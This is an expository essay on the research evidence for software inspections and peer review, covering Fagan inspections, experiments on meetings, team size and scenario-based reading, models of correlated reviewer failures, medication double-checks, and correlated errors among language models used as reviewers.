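The usual alternative was a walk-through, in which colleagues also met to go over a piece of work. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for managers and moderators, describes a typical one. The developer schedules the meeting, chooses the reviewers, and usually leads the discussion and reads out the work. Nobody has to approve the corrections before the project moves on. Fagan adds that people use the same meeting to learn about the design, discuss alternatives and look for errors.

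In an inspection, the moderator has most of that control. Fagan thought it was usually best to choose a moderator from an unrelated project, to keep the inspection objective, and IBM barred members of the development team from the role. The moderator also decides when the work is finished, so authors do not approve their own corrections, which can introduce new errors.

Inspections also separate finding errors from fixing them. The team may note an obvious solution but must not go looking for one. Fagan's reason was that a team works best with one objective at a time. In his later history, he reports that adding even one more objective made inspections significantly worse at finding defects, though he gives no figures.

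The author still takes part. The designer explains the work at the overview and then attends the inspection. In the 1976 version, the reader is usually the coder. This helps when the team inspects a design, because the coder has to describe how to build something that another person designed, which can reveal misunderstandings. When the team inspects code, it can mean that authors interpret their own work. IBM told moderators to choose a reader other than the developer, so that the developer's interpretation could not accidentally hide an error.

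Authors can influence a review in other ways too. Under NASA's current guide, *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, the author helps the moderator decide which parts of the work deserve most attention and what expertise the team needs, then answers questions at the meeting. The inspectors often come from the same project or a neighbouring one. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) attributes this to an assumption that people who know the software will find more defects.

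Fagan's inspectors don't have context independence, because they hear the author's account of the work before they examine it. That account might help them understand the work or lead them into the author's mistakes. The industrial figures can't show which effect is larger, because the author took part in the standard process.

### Keeping results out of appraisals

Fagan wrote that managers should not use inspection results to appraise programmers "under any circumstances". The results were meant to show programmers which errors they tended to make, within days of making them. Sceptics expected managers to use the results for appraisal anyway. Fagan replied that he had found no case of results being used against anyone in three years, with hundreds of programmers and tens of managers.

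That is one advocate's experience, and the process did give managers information about individual programmers' errors. Fagan's sample report goes to two managers, names the programmer, and comes with a count of errors in the module. IBM described this visibility as a difference from walk-throughs, which kept shortcomings within the team. Its manual also includes a chart of individual error rates. The rule therefore depended on managers choosing not to use information they already had.

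Later versions tried to reduce the temptation by usually excluding managers. NASA advises against putting managers on an inspection team unless they wrote the work or have essential expertise. Even then, it says nobody should use the defects to evaluate authors.

### The results from IBM and Aetna

Fagan defined an inspection's error detection efficiency as the number of errors it found divided by the number present beforehand, which is the same as recall. His best-known figure for this measure, 82%, comes from one program written in 1975 at the insurance company Aetna.

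Two programmers wrote the program in COBOL, a language for business software. It had eight modules and 4,439 statements, and three to five people took part in the inspections. The design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. Inspection therefore found about 82% of the known errors, or roughly 170 in the whole program, compared with 35 found afterwards.

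Six months without a reported error is a good sign, but it does not prove that the total was 46. If the program contained another 10 errors per thousand statements that nobody had run into, the inspections found 68% of the total. The PSP figures have the same weakness.

The Aetna teams also inspected 652 statements an hour for the design and 539 for the code, much faster than the 130 and 150 in Fagan's guidelines for systems programming. Fagan expected inspections of business applications to go faster, but the result still fits poorly with the evidence from PSP courses that reviewers should read no more than about 200 lines an hour. It makes the case for any universal speed limit look weaker.

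Aetna's estimating software had predicted that designing, coding and unit testing the program would take 62 programmer-days. The work took 46.5, including the inspection meetings, which was 25% less than predicted. But this compares the project with a forecast, and no second team wrote the same program without inspections.

At IBM, Fagan studied part of a large operating system that three people designed and 13 coded. It went through a design inspection, a code inspection and a third inspection after unit testing. Coding productivity was 23% higher than without inspections, even after counting the time spent on inspections and the resulting repairs. Per thousand lines of code, the design inspection saved a net 94 programmer-hours and the code inspection saved 51, while the third inspection took 20 more than it saved.

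Fagan worried about the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder because they know someone is studying them. He therefore took a random sample of later work, done after inspections had become routine, and found that productivity was still 22% above the old level. This makes the Hawthorne effect an unlikely explanation. But the later work was also inspected, so the sample doesn't replace a comparison group. The figure for work without inspections came from IBM's previous experience.

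In the other IBM result, an inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines between the end of unit testing and system testing than a sample that had gone through walk-throughs. This is better evidence than the 82% in one respect, because it counts the errors left for later testers to find and doesn't depend on knowing the original total. It does assume that the two samples started with similar numbers of errors. Inspections and walk-throughs also differ in their moderators, checklists, records and follow-up, any of which could account for the difference.

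### 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs uncrewed space missions for NASA, adopted Fagan's method in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 JPL inspections from five projects up to April 1990. Only 34 were inspections of code, and the rest were of requirements, designs and test documents. JPL's product assurance staff, whose job is quality control, supplied 70% of the moderators. After the meeting, people could discuss solutions in an optional "third hour".

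An average inspection involved about five people, covered 35 pages and took 27.7 staff-hours. It found 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones. Kelly and colleagues calculate that a defect took 1.1 hours to find and 0.5 hours to fix, while recent JPL projects had spent 5 to 17 hours fixing each defect in formal testing.

The comparison is skewed in favor of inspections because three-quarters of the defects they found were minor, and lack of clarity was among the most common complaints. Formal testing probably catches few defects of that sort. If all the inspection time is divided among the major defects alone, each took 6.6 hours, which is within the range for testing. That calculation is too harsh on inspections, since the minor defects had some value and the testing figure may leave out the time needed to find a defect. Still, inspections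 probably save less time than the figures of 1.6 hours per defect for inspection and 5 to 17 for testing suggest.

JPL also compared code inspections with audits by a single reviewer, and the inspections found about three times as many defects per page. But code was not assigned to the two methods at random, and all the audited code was new, while much of the inspected code was reused. An inspection also takes several people's time, so the inspections may not have found more defects per person-hour.

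Kelly and colleagues left out 11 reports of inspections that had broken the basic rules. This makes sense for learning how a proper inspection performs, but an organisation adopting the method should expect some improper ones. The study also did not follow the products into use, so it gives no estimate of recall.

### What share of defects is typical?

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, used published results to estimate what share of defects an organisation could reasonably expect an inspection to find. Their most likely value was 57% for both design and code inspections, with a range of 25% to 84% for designs and 19% to 70% for code. The next table uses some of the results they collected to show why these ranges are so wide.

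| Project | What the figure covers | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Respond, 6,271 lines | All inspections together | 93% |
| Aetna, 4,439 statements | Design and code inspections together | 82% |
| Real-time system, about 700,000 lines | Code inspections | 64% |
| Real-time system, about 700,000 lines | Design inspections | 54% |
| Hewlett-Packard sales and inventory system | Code inspections, counting only defects that testing could also find | 19% |

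The two highest figures come from small programs and combine several inspections. If two successive inspections each caught 57% of the defects that reached them, together they would remove 82% of the defects present at the start, which is Aetna's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because coding errors pass through only one of the two inspections. But the calculation shows that Aetna's result does not require unusually good inspectors, and that 82% is too high to expect from a single review.

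Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) similarly reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. The two summaries are only partly independent because both draw on the published literature. Briand and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with encouraging results may be more likely to have collected data and to publish it. The typical published detection rate may therefore be higher than the typical rate in industry.

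### Did the inspections cause the gains?

The organisations behind these figures did not randomly assign projects to inspection or another method. A manager who introduces inspections may also be more careful about other things. At IBM, Fagan first set measurable criteria for when each stage of work was finished. He says this alone removed many misunderstandings, so some of the improvement in his projects may have come from those criteria.

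The reports also leave out false rejections. They count the errors that a team agreed on, but not the correct passages that it questioned or had the author change. Having the author present could reduce false rejections, because the author can explain why something odd is right. Without these counts, we can't compare an inspection team's false rejection rate with a language model's.

The evidence on cost has weaknesses too. Briand and colleagues estimated by simulation that adding code inspections to testing cuts the cost of finding and fixing defects by 39% on average. They assume that fixes never introduce new defects and that testing eventually finds every defect the inspectors miss, and they don't account for delay. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened one release of AT&T's telephone-switching software from 60 weeks to 70, because the release needed about 1,500 inspections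 with four or more people at each. They accept that inspections find defects, but conclude that studies often overstate the benefits and understate the costs.

In *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?*, Jeary, Phalp and colleagues asked why the method had become obsolete in industry despite the evidence for it. NASA still recommends inspections or peer reviews for software that affects safety or the success of a mission. Fagan, who by then ran a company that taught the full process, blamed disappointing results on organisations that carried out only part of it or did it badly. He may have been right, but if we attribute every poor result to poor implementation, no report from industry can count as evidence against the method.

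## Which parts of an inspection find the defects?

Companies usually adopted all the parts of a Fagan inspection together, so their results can't show which part found the defects. In the 1990s, Adam Porter of the University of Maryland, Lawrence Votta of AT&T's Bell Laboratories and several colleagues began to vary the parts separately.

### Do meetings find defects?

Fagan left the search for errors to the meeting. On this view, inspectors first find most errors there because a group notices things its members would miss alone.

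Votta checked this in 1993 using design inspections at AT&T. For each inspection, he calculated the meeting gain rate, the share of reported faults that nobody had found before the meeting. It averaged about 5%, so if an inspection reported 20 faults, reviewers had typically found 19 of them before they met. Two later papers that Votta co-wrote give different sizes for this study. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) gives 20 inspections, while *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) gives 50.

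The 1997 paper also reports a very different gain rate for code inspections at the same company, where 30% of defects first came up at the meeting. To explain the difference, Porter and colleagues suggest that design inspections have larger teams, which find more defects before the meeting, and that reviewers may prepare more carefully for designs because mistakes in them do more damage.

McCarthy and colleagues noticed that high gain rates went with particular developers. They surveyed developers and learned that some searched for faults while preparing and used the meeting to report them. Others prepared as Fagan had intended, by getting familiar with the code, and left the search for the meeting. A high gain rate may therefore mean only that people postponed their search.

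They also reviewed an observer's notes, which had enough detail for 40% of the code inspections. Only 30% of the meeting gains in those inspections came during or just after a visible group discussion. That would be roughly one in ten of all defects found. The count probably misses some benefits of discussion, since a remark early in a meeting can help someone find a fault much later. Still, it suggests that people find many defects in meetings simply because the meeting makes them read the code again.

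### A second reading instead of a meeting

If so, reviewers might do just as well by rereading the work alone. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students, who worked in teams of three to inspect two software specifications, one for a water-level monitor with 42 known faults and one for a car's cruise control with 26. Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours each. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams found, with the number of teams in brackets.

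| First phase, working alone | Second phase | Water-level monitor | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read without recording faults | Meet to find faults | 38% (1) | 15% (4) |
| Search for faults | Meet to collect faults and find more | 29% (1) | 23% (2) |
| Search for faults | Search again, still alone | 47% (4) | 42% (1) |

McCarthy and colleagues report averages of 19%, 23% and 46% for the three methods. These exaggerate the advantage of skipping the meeting, because four of the five teams that skipped it had the water-level specification, where every method found more faults. Weighting the two specifications equally gives averages of about 27%, 26% and 45%. Teams that skipped the meeting still did much better, but each comparison within a specification has only one team on one side or the other. McCarthy and colleagues said they needed more data.

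Porter and Votta (1997), in *What Makes Inspections Work?*, report that across students and, later, 27 professional developers, inspections without meetings found more defects than inspections with them. The first individual search went about equally well whether or not a meeting followed, but in the second phase, people searching alone found more new defects than people in a meeting did. They also found no sign that meetings were better at finding any particular class of defect. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate among language models, voting on separate answers did better.

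Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran a separate experiment with 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, although the participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, re-analysed the two experiments in a common framework and found many similarities. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that meetings find few additional defects for the effort they take, but it is less clear that a second solo reading finds more.

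### What meetings are good for

Johnson and Tjahjono did find one clear benefit of meetings. Groups that met were significantly better at removing false positives, which are reported defects that are not real.

In code inspections at Lucent Technologies, the company that took over Bell Laboratories from AT&T, only 13% of the issues that reviewers raised while preparing were true defects, meaning problems that affected how the program ran. Many of the others concerned readability or coding style. The meetings rejected 26% of the issues, which removed some false alarms but left many. Of the issues that teams recorded at meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% led to changes in readability or style, and 22% led to no change.

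These counts show that human reviewers working without specific instructions can raise many complaints for every serious defect they find. We can't calculate a false rejection rate from them, because they leave out the correct passages that reviewers accepted.

Meetings can also reject real defects. These meeting losses, faults that someone found while preparing but the team left out of its report, averaged about 5% in the student experiment for teams that had searched before meeting. At Lucent, nobody knew how many of the rejected issues were real, and Porter and colleagues assumed the number was small. The author of the inspected work attended these meetings and kept the list of defects. The researchers later used the author's repair forms and interviews with the author to decide which issues were true defects, so some of the "false positives" may be real problems that an author didn't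 accept.

A team could do this filtering without a meeting, for example by having someone check each complaint separately. Lucent tried a web-based system called HyperCode, in which reviewers saw one another's comments almost immediately and authors could start repairs without waiting for a meeting. Porter and Votta report that in early results, inspections took about 25% less calendar time with no apparent loss of effectiveness.

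### One, two or four reviewers

The Lucent inspections were part of an 18-month experiment on a working project, a compiler for the language that Lucent used to describe data in its telephone switches. Whenever a programmer finished a unit of code, typically about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose how to inspect it:

- with one, two or four reviewers per team, in addition to the author;
- with one team or two separate teams;
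- if there were two teams, with or without repairs between their inspections.

The researchers drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six of whom were building the compiler. Reviewers searched for defects before the meeting but had no checklists or assigned specialities. One of the researchers, Harvey Siy, joined the project to run the experiment and attended 125 of the 130 meetings.

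In 88 inspections, teams of two reviewers found about as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four. One reviewer working with the author found fewer. Two reviewers did as well in separate inspections as in the same one, which is more evidence that it matters little whether reviewers meet.

Repairing the code before a second team saw it did not clearly help either, and it could cause long delays. With teams of two, the median wait from requesting an inspection to completing the last meeting was 20 working days, twice as long as for the other arrangements. Scheduling the second inspection took up much of the extra time. Only four inspections used this arrangement before the researchers dropped it.

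The result for two and four reviewers doesn't prove that the extra two were useless. Porter and colleagues' simulations had suggested that five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found. But the simulated code averaged at least 53 defects per thousand lines, whereas the real inspections found a median of 12. Unless the inspections missed more than three-quarters of the defects, the real code had fewer than the simulated code. Chance affects the results more when there are fewer defects, so the experiment may have been less sensitive than planned.

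The result is also puzzling, because reviewers in teams of four each found about as many defects while preparing as reviewers in teams of two, and they seldom found the same ones. Four people should therefore have found more in total. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have rejected more real defects at the meeting, since they did reject more issues. Teams of four may also have been somewhat better, but the experiment was too small to show it. The practical advice for a manager is much the same either way, because the second pair of reviewers used a lot more staff time and brought no detectable gain.

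### The code and the people

Results varied widely even among inspections arranged the same way. To find out why, Porter, Siy and colleagues built a statistical model of the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections (*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, 1997). Three factors explained about 50% of the variation: the size of the code, its function within the compiler, and whether either of two particular reviewers took part. Porter and Votta attributed only 3% to process structure, meaning the number of reviewers, the number of teams and the repair rule.

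The 50% reflects both how many defects the code contains and how well the team inspects it. A long piece of code usually contains more defects than a short one, so a team can find more in it without inspecting it any better. Based on the figures in the follow-up study, the size and function of the code account for roughly 28% of the variation, the two reviewers for 18%, and structure for 2%. Only the reviewers' share is much evidence of skill at inspection. That share is still far larger than the one for structure, though it comes from just two people in a pool of 11.

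All these percentages are approximate. Different programmers wrote different parts of the compiler at different times, so an apparent effect of the code's function may really come from its author or the stage of the project. Porter and colleagues also tried several models before choosing this one, partly because it was easy to interpret. A model chosen that way usually explains less of the variation in new data than in the data used to build it.

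The follow-up also makes the poor result for single reviewers less certain. Once the model accounted for the code and the two influential reviewers, team size made no significant difference. Only seven inspections used a single one-person team, and Reviewer F, one of the two influential reviewers, did none of them.

However, this adjustment may hide an advantage of larger teams. If a company doesn't know who its best reviewer is, picking four people at random from a pool of 11 gives it a 36% chance of including that person, compared with 9% if it picks one. If it does know, it can assign that person directly. Porter and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers carefully and studying how the best ones read.

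### Giving each reviewer a task

Choosing better reviewers only helps if there are enough of them. Another approach is to give ordinary reviewers better instructions. In 1985, David Parnas and David Weiss proposed a way to do this called active design reviews. They thought group meetings found few faults for the time they took, and that reviewers who had to check everything could get lost in unnecessary detail. Their method gives each reviewer a particular aspect of the design to examine and questions that require using the document. For example, a reviewer might be asked to write down every error a function can produce. This requires careful reading, whereas a reviewer asked whether the design lists every error could answer "yes" after a quick skim.

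Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) developed a related idea, scenario-based reading, in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. A scenario is a set of questions and instructions for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions. Each reviewer on a team gets a different scenario, in the hope that distinct tasks will leave fewer gaps than asking everyone to look for everything.

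The experiments Porter and Votta describe involved 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, in 23 teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements specifications using some combination of scenarios, checklists and unguided reading. Scenarios led to a higher detection rate than either other method. Reviewers who used a scenario found more of the defects it was designed for and were no worse at finding others. Checklists were no better than unguided reading.

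*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) lists several weaknesses of checklists that might explain this. Checklists usually cover the kinds of defect that an organisation has found before, so reviewers may overlook new kinds. They often contain too many questions, seldom explain how to answer them, and don't require reviewers to show their work. The PSP's personal checklists, which programmers apply one item at a time, avoid some of these problems.

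Laitenberger and colleagues tested another kind of scenario, called perspective-based reading, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Reviewers examined code from the point of view of someone who would have to work with it, and had to produce something as they read, such as a description of what the code did or a set of test cases. In an initial study and two repetitions, pairs of reviewers using this method found more defects than pairs using checklists and spent less effort per defect. These were quasi-experiments, which lack full random assignment, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gain.

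Two student experiments mentioned by Laitenberger and colleagues did not confirm the advantage of scenarios based on classes of defect. The researchers who ran them said the students had little experience of the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. A combined analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain. In another experiment, students using scenarios based on a program's inputs, files, inquiries and outputs found fewer defects on average than students reading without guidance. The researchers thought differences in experience had distorted that result. Scenarios may help only reviewers who know enough to follow the instructions.

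The successful experiments both gave reviewers detailed instructions and varied those instructions within each team. The detailed instructions probably mattered more than the variation. Scenario readers became better at finding their assigned defects without becoming worse at finding others, so they did not merely divide up the same work. Lucent's unguided reviewers seldom found the same defects, so giving them different tasks would have prevented little duplicated effort.

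### Why structure and independence are different

The 3% figure doesn't measure how much an independent reader adds, because every Lucent inspection, even one with a "single" reviewer, had at least one reviewer who had not written the code. The experiment compared one, two and four independent readers, and different ways of organising them, but it had no group in which authors inspected their own code alone.

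The student experiment on meetings has the same limit. The people who wrote the specifications were not on the teams and did not attend the meetings. To test independence directly, researchers would need to choose at random which work is reviewed by its authors and which by other people, and give both groups the same reading time and instructions. The records from Organisations B and C come closer, but the authors always reviewed first and nobody assigned the work at random.

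The experiments suggest that once someone other than the author is reviewing the work, the reviewer's skill and a specific task matter more than an extra meeting, a larger team or a second round. The evidence on skill comes from the Lucent experiment, which gave no reviewer a specific task, so the evidence on tasks comes from the scenario and perspective experiments.

Reviewers can also be independent of the author while working on the same project. The two reviewers in Porter and colleagues' model were both on the team building the compiler. Reviewers from that team raised more issues on average than outsiders did, although a large share concerned readability and style, perhaps because these reviewers expected to maintain the code themselves. Reviewer F, an exception, found almost as many true defects as style problems. The model can't separate the effect of inside knowledge from that of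 general skill, but working closely on the same product clearly did not stop this reviewer from finding faults in colleagues' code.

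## When do two reviewers miss the same errors?

Suppose two reviewers each miss half of the defects in a program. If their misses are statistically independent, a quarter of the defects get past both. Independence here means that one reviewer missing a defect doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Reviewers rarely meet this condition, even if they never speak to each other, because some defects are harder for both of them to find.

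### When everyone finds the same defects hard

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the effect of this for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote of the versions decides the output. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed that the same argument applies to people looking for faults in a single program.

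Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer, picked at random from some population, misses defect *x*. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that particular defect with probability *t*(*x*)², so for one known defect the multiplication is correct. For a defect picked at random, we have to average *t*² over all the defects, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average:

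P(both miss) = E[*t*²] = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*)

Here E is the average over defects, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between defects. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every defect is equally hard.

For example, suppose half of the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 50% of all defects. Two reviewers both miss 4% of the easy defects and 64% of the hard ones, or 34% overall. This is the 25% we get by multiplying their average miss rates, plus the 9% variance in miss rates across defects. Hard defects make up 80% of those the first reviewer misses, so the second reviewer misses 68% of what the first one missed.

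The second reviewer still helps, reducing the share of defects missed from 50% to 34%. A third reduces it to 26%, and ten reviewers together miss about 5%. If their misses were independent, three would miss 12.5% and ten would miss 0.1%.

These figures assume that one objection is enough to catch a defect. If the team takes a majority vote instead, extra reviewers don't help in this example. Three reviewers who vote would miss about 10% of the easy defects and 90% of the hard ones, which is still 50% of all defects. More voters would only make the team more likely to find the easy defects and miss the hard ones.

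The gap between the true figure and the multiplied one can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying that rate by itself gives 0.0034% as the share of inputs on which two programs would fail together, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

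Eckhardt and Lee's analysis applies when a developer sends a draft to the same model in two separate sessions. Here *t*(*x*) is the chance that one session misses error *x*. If the model catches the same errors in every session, the second session finds no new errors.

### When reviewers find different things hard

Two reviewers may also differ in what they find difficult. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to this case by giving each method of working its own difficulty function. For reviewers of types A and B, the result is

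P(both miss) = E[*t*ᴀ] × E[*t*ʙ] + Cov(*t*ᴀ, *t*ʙ)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the defects that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

With the same defects as before, B's difficulties might instead mirror A's. A misses the first half 20% of the time and the second half 80% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each reviewer still misses 50% of the defects on average, but the chance that both miss any given defect is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. This is better than the 25% that independence would give, because each reviewer is good at finding the defects the other tends to miss.

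Real reviewers are unlikely to be such perfect opposites. But *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that even when the covariance is positive, Eckhardt and Lee's result for two reviewers of the same kind is the worst case. This assumes the two kinds are equally good. If two A reviewers do much better together than two B reviewers, they may also do better than one of each.

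Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. Students learned either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and each then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers, and the table shows the percentage of faults missed. Nobody worked in pairs, so the figures for pairs were calculated from individual results.

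| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| One tester | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| Two checkers | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| Two testers | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| One of each | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4 | 21.7 |

On both programs, a checker and a tester together missed fewer faults than two checkers or two testers, even though testers were worse than checkers. In Program 2, the mixed pair also missed fewer faults than it would have if the two people's misses were independent. One fault there was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers, and another by 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers. The advantage of mixing is more dependable than this better-than-independent result, because each program had only eight faults. A few unusual faults can therefore change the covariance a lot, and its sign differed between the two programs.

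The checkers and testers also used very different methods. Running a program produces evidence that reading it doesn't, so these figures don't show that two readers from different backgrounds would complement each other as well.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. It studied people writing programs rather than reviewing them, but the same question applies to reviewers.

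Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each also had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested 28th version.

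Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student also forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson believed that ambiguities in the specification did not cause these mistakes. The common faults they had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from a single classroom. When asked which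 parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Voting still made programs much more reliable. A single program failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on an average of 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%, so engineers who assumed independence would have expected roughly 30 times fewer failures than they got. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out in their 2001 review that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

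Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that the programming process was casual, the program was small, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said their own experiment, in which teams used six programming languages, had produced very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They mainly argued that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. They also said the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ.

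Some of the criticism was fair. Student programs of at most about 1,000 lines can't show how often large professional systems fail together, and the original paper had said that its result might not extend to other programs. But a later NASA project with 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in it. This largely settles that working separately isn't enough to guarantee independent failures. Neither side had compared two processes on the same task, so it remained unclear whether a stricter process would make shared failures rarer.

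### Knowing the first verdict

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because one influences the other. In many hospitals, a second nurse must check a dose before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and the dose from the original order. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose the first nurse calculated.

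In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of those, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent, and the other 3,296 were primed. For the remaining doses, the double-check was incomplete or missing.

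Where double-checking was mandatory, it made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where double-checking was optional, the odds were 29% lower when nurses did it, but the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful anyway.

One explanation, argued in the 2026 review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, is that a primed nurse tends to see what the first nurse expected. The study fits this explanation but doesn't test it, since its 36 independent checks are too few to compare with the primed ones. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found the same gap across the field in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). Only three of the 13 studies they reviewed reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks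 from primed ones. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

In its guidelines, the institute assumes that two people working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial from 2026, gives some evidence on this. In simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses checked medicines both alone and in pairs, with each member of a pair checking separately. Nurses working alone found 66.3% of the errors and pairs found 77.7%.

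If each nurse in a pair had checked as well as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been independent, pairs would have found about 89% of the errors. The shortfall could arise because some errors are harder to find than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. But the trial also found social loafing, in which people put in less effort when someone else is doing the same job. Nurses with under five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking did not significantly improve these nurses' detection rate, but it raised experienced nurses' rate from 63.2% to 82.5%.

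The trial compared independent double-checks with single checks, so it didn't measure how much harm priming does. But priming could add to the errors that both reviewers miss because some defects are hard to find. In the earlier example with easy and hard defects, both reviewers missed 34% of the defects. If the second reviewer adopted the first one's verdict half the time and checked properly the other half, that figure would rise to 42%.

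### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again. People who use several models as reviewers have the same hope, that the models will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, a collection of test results from Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared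 with 13% at random.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people write multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options. Two strangers taking the same exam would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), the amount of agreement varied widely between questions. On 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, which is what random choice would produce, to 100%.

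Some of the overlap comes from the models' origins. On the HuggingFace questions, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on errors was about 7 points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same basic architecture, with other factors held constant. But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

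More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. The prediction rises to 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace the rise was smaller, about 5 percentage points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so a raw agreement rate makes good models look alike. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

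CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

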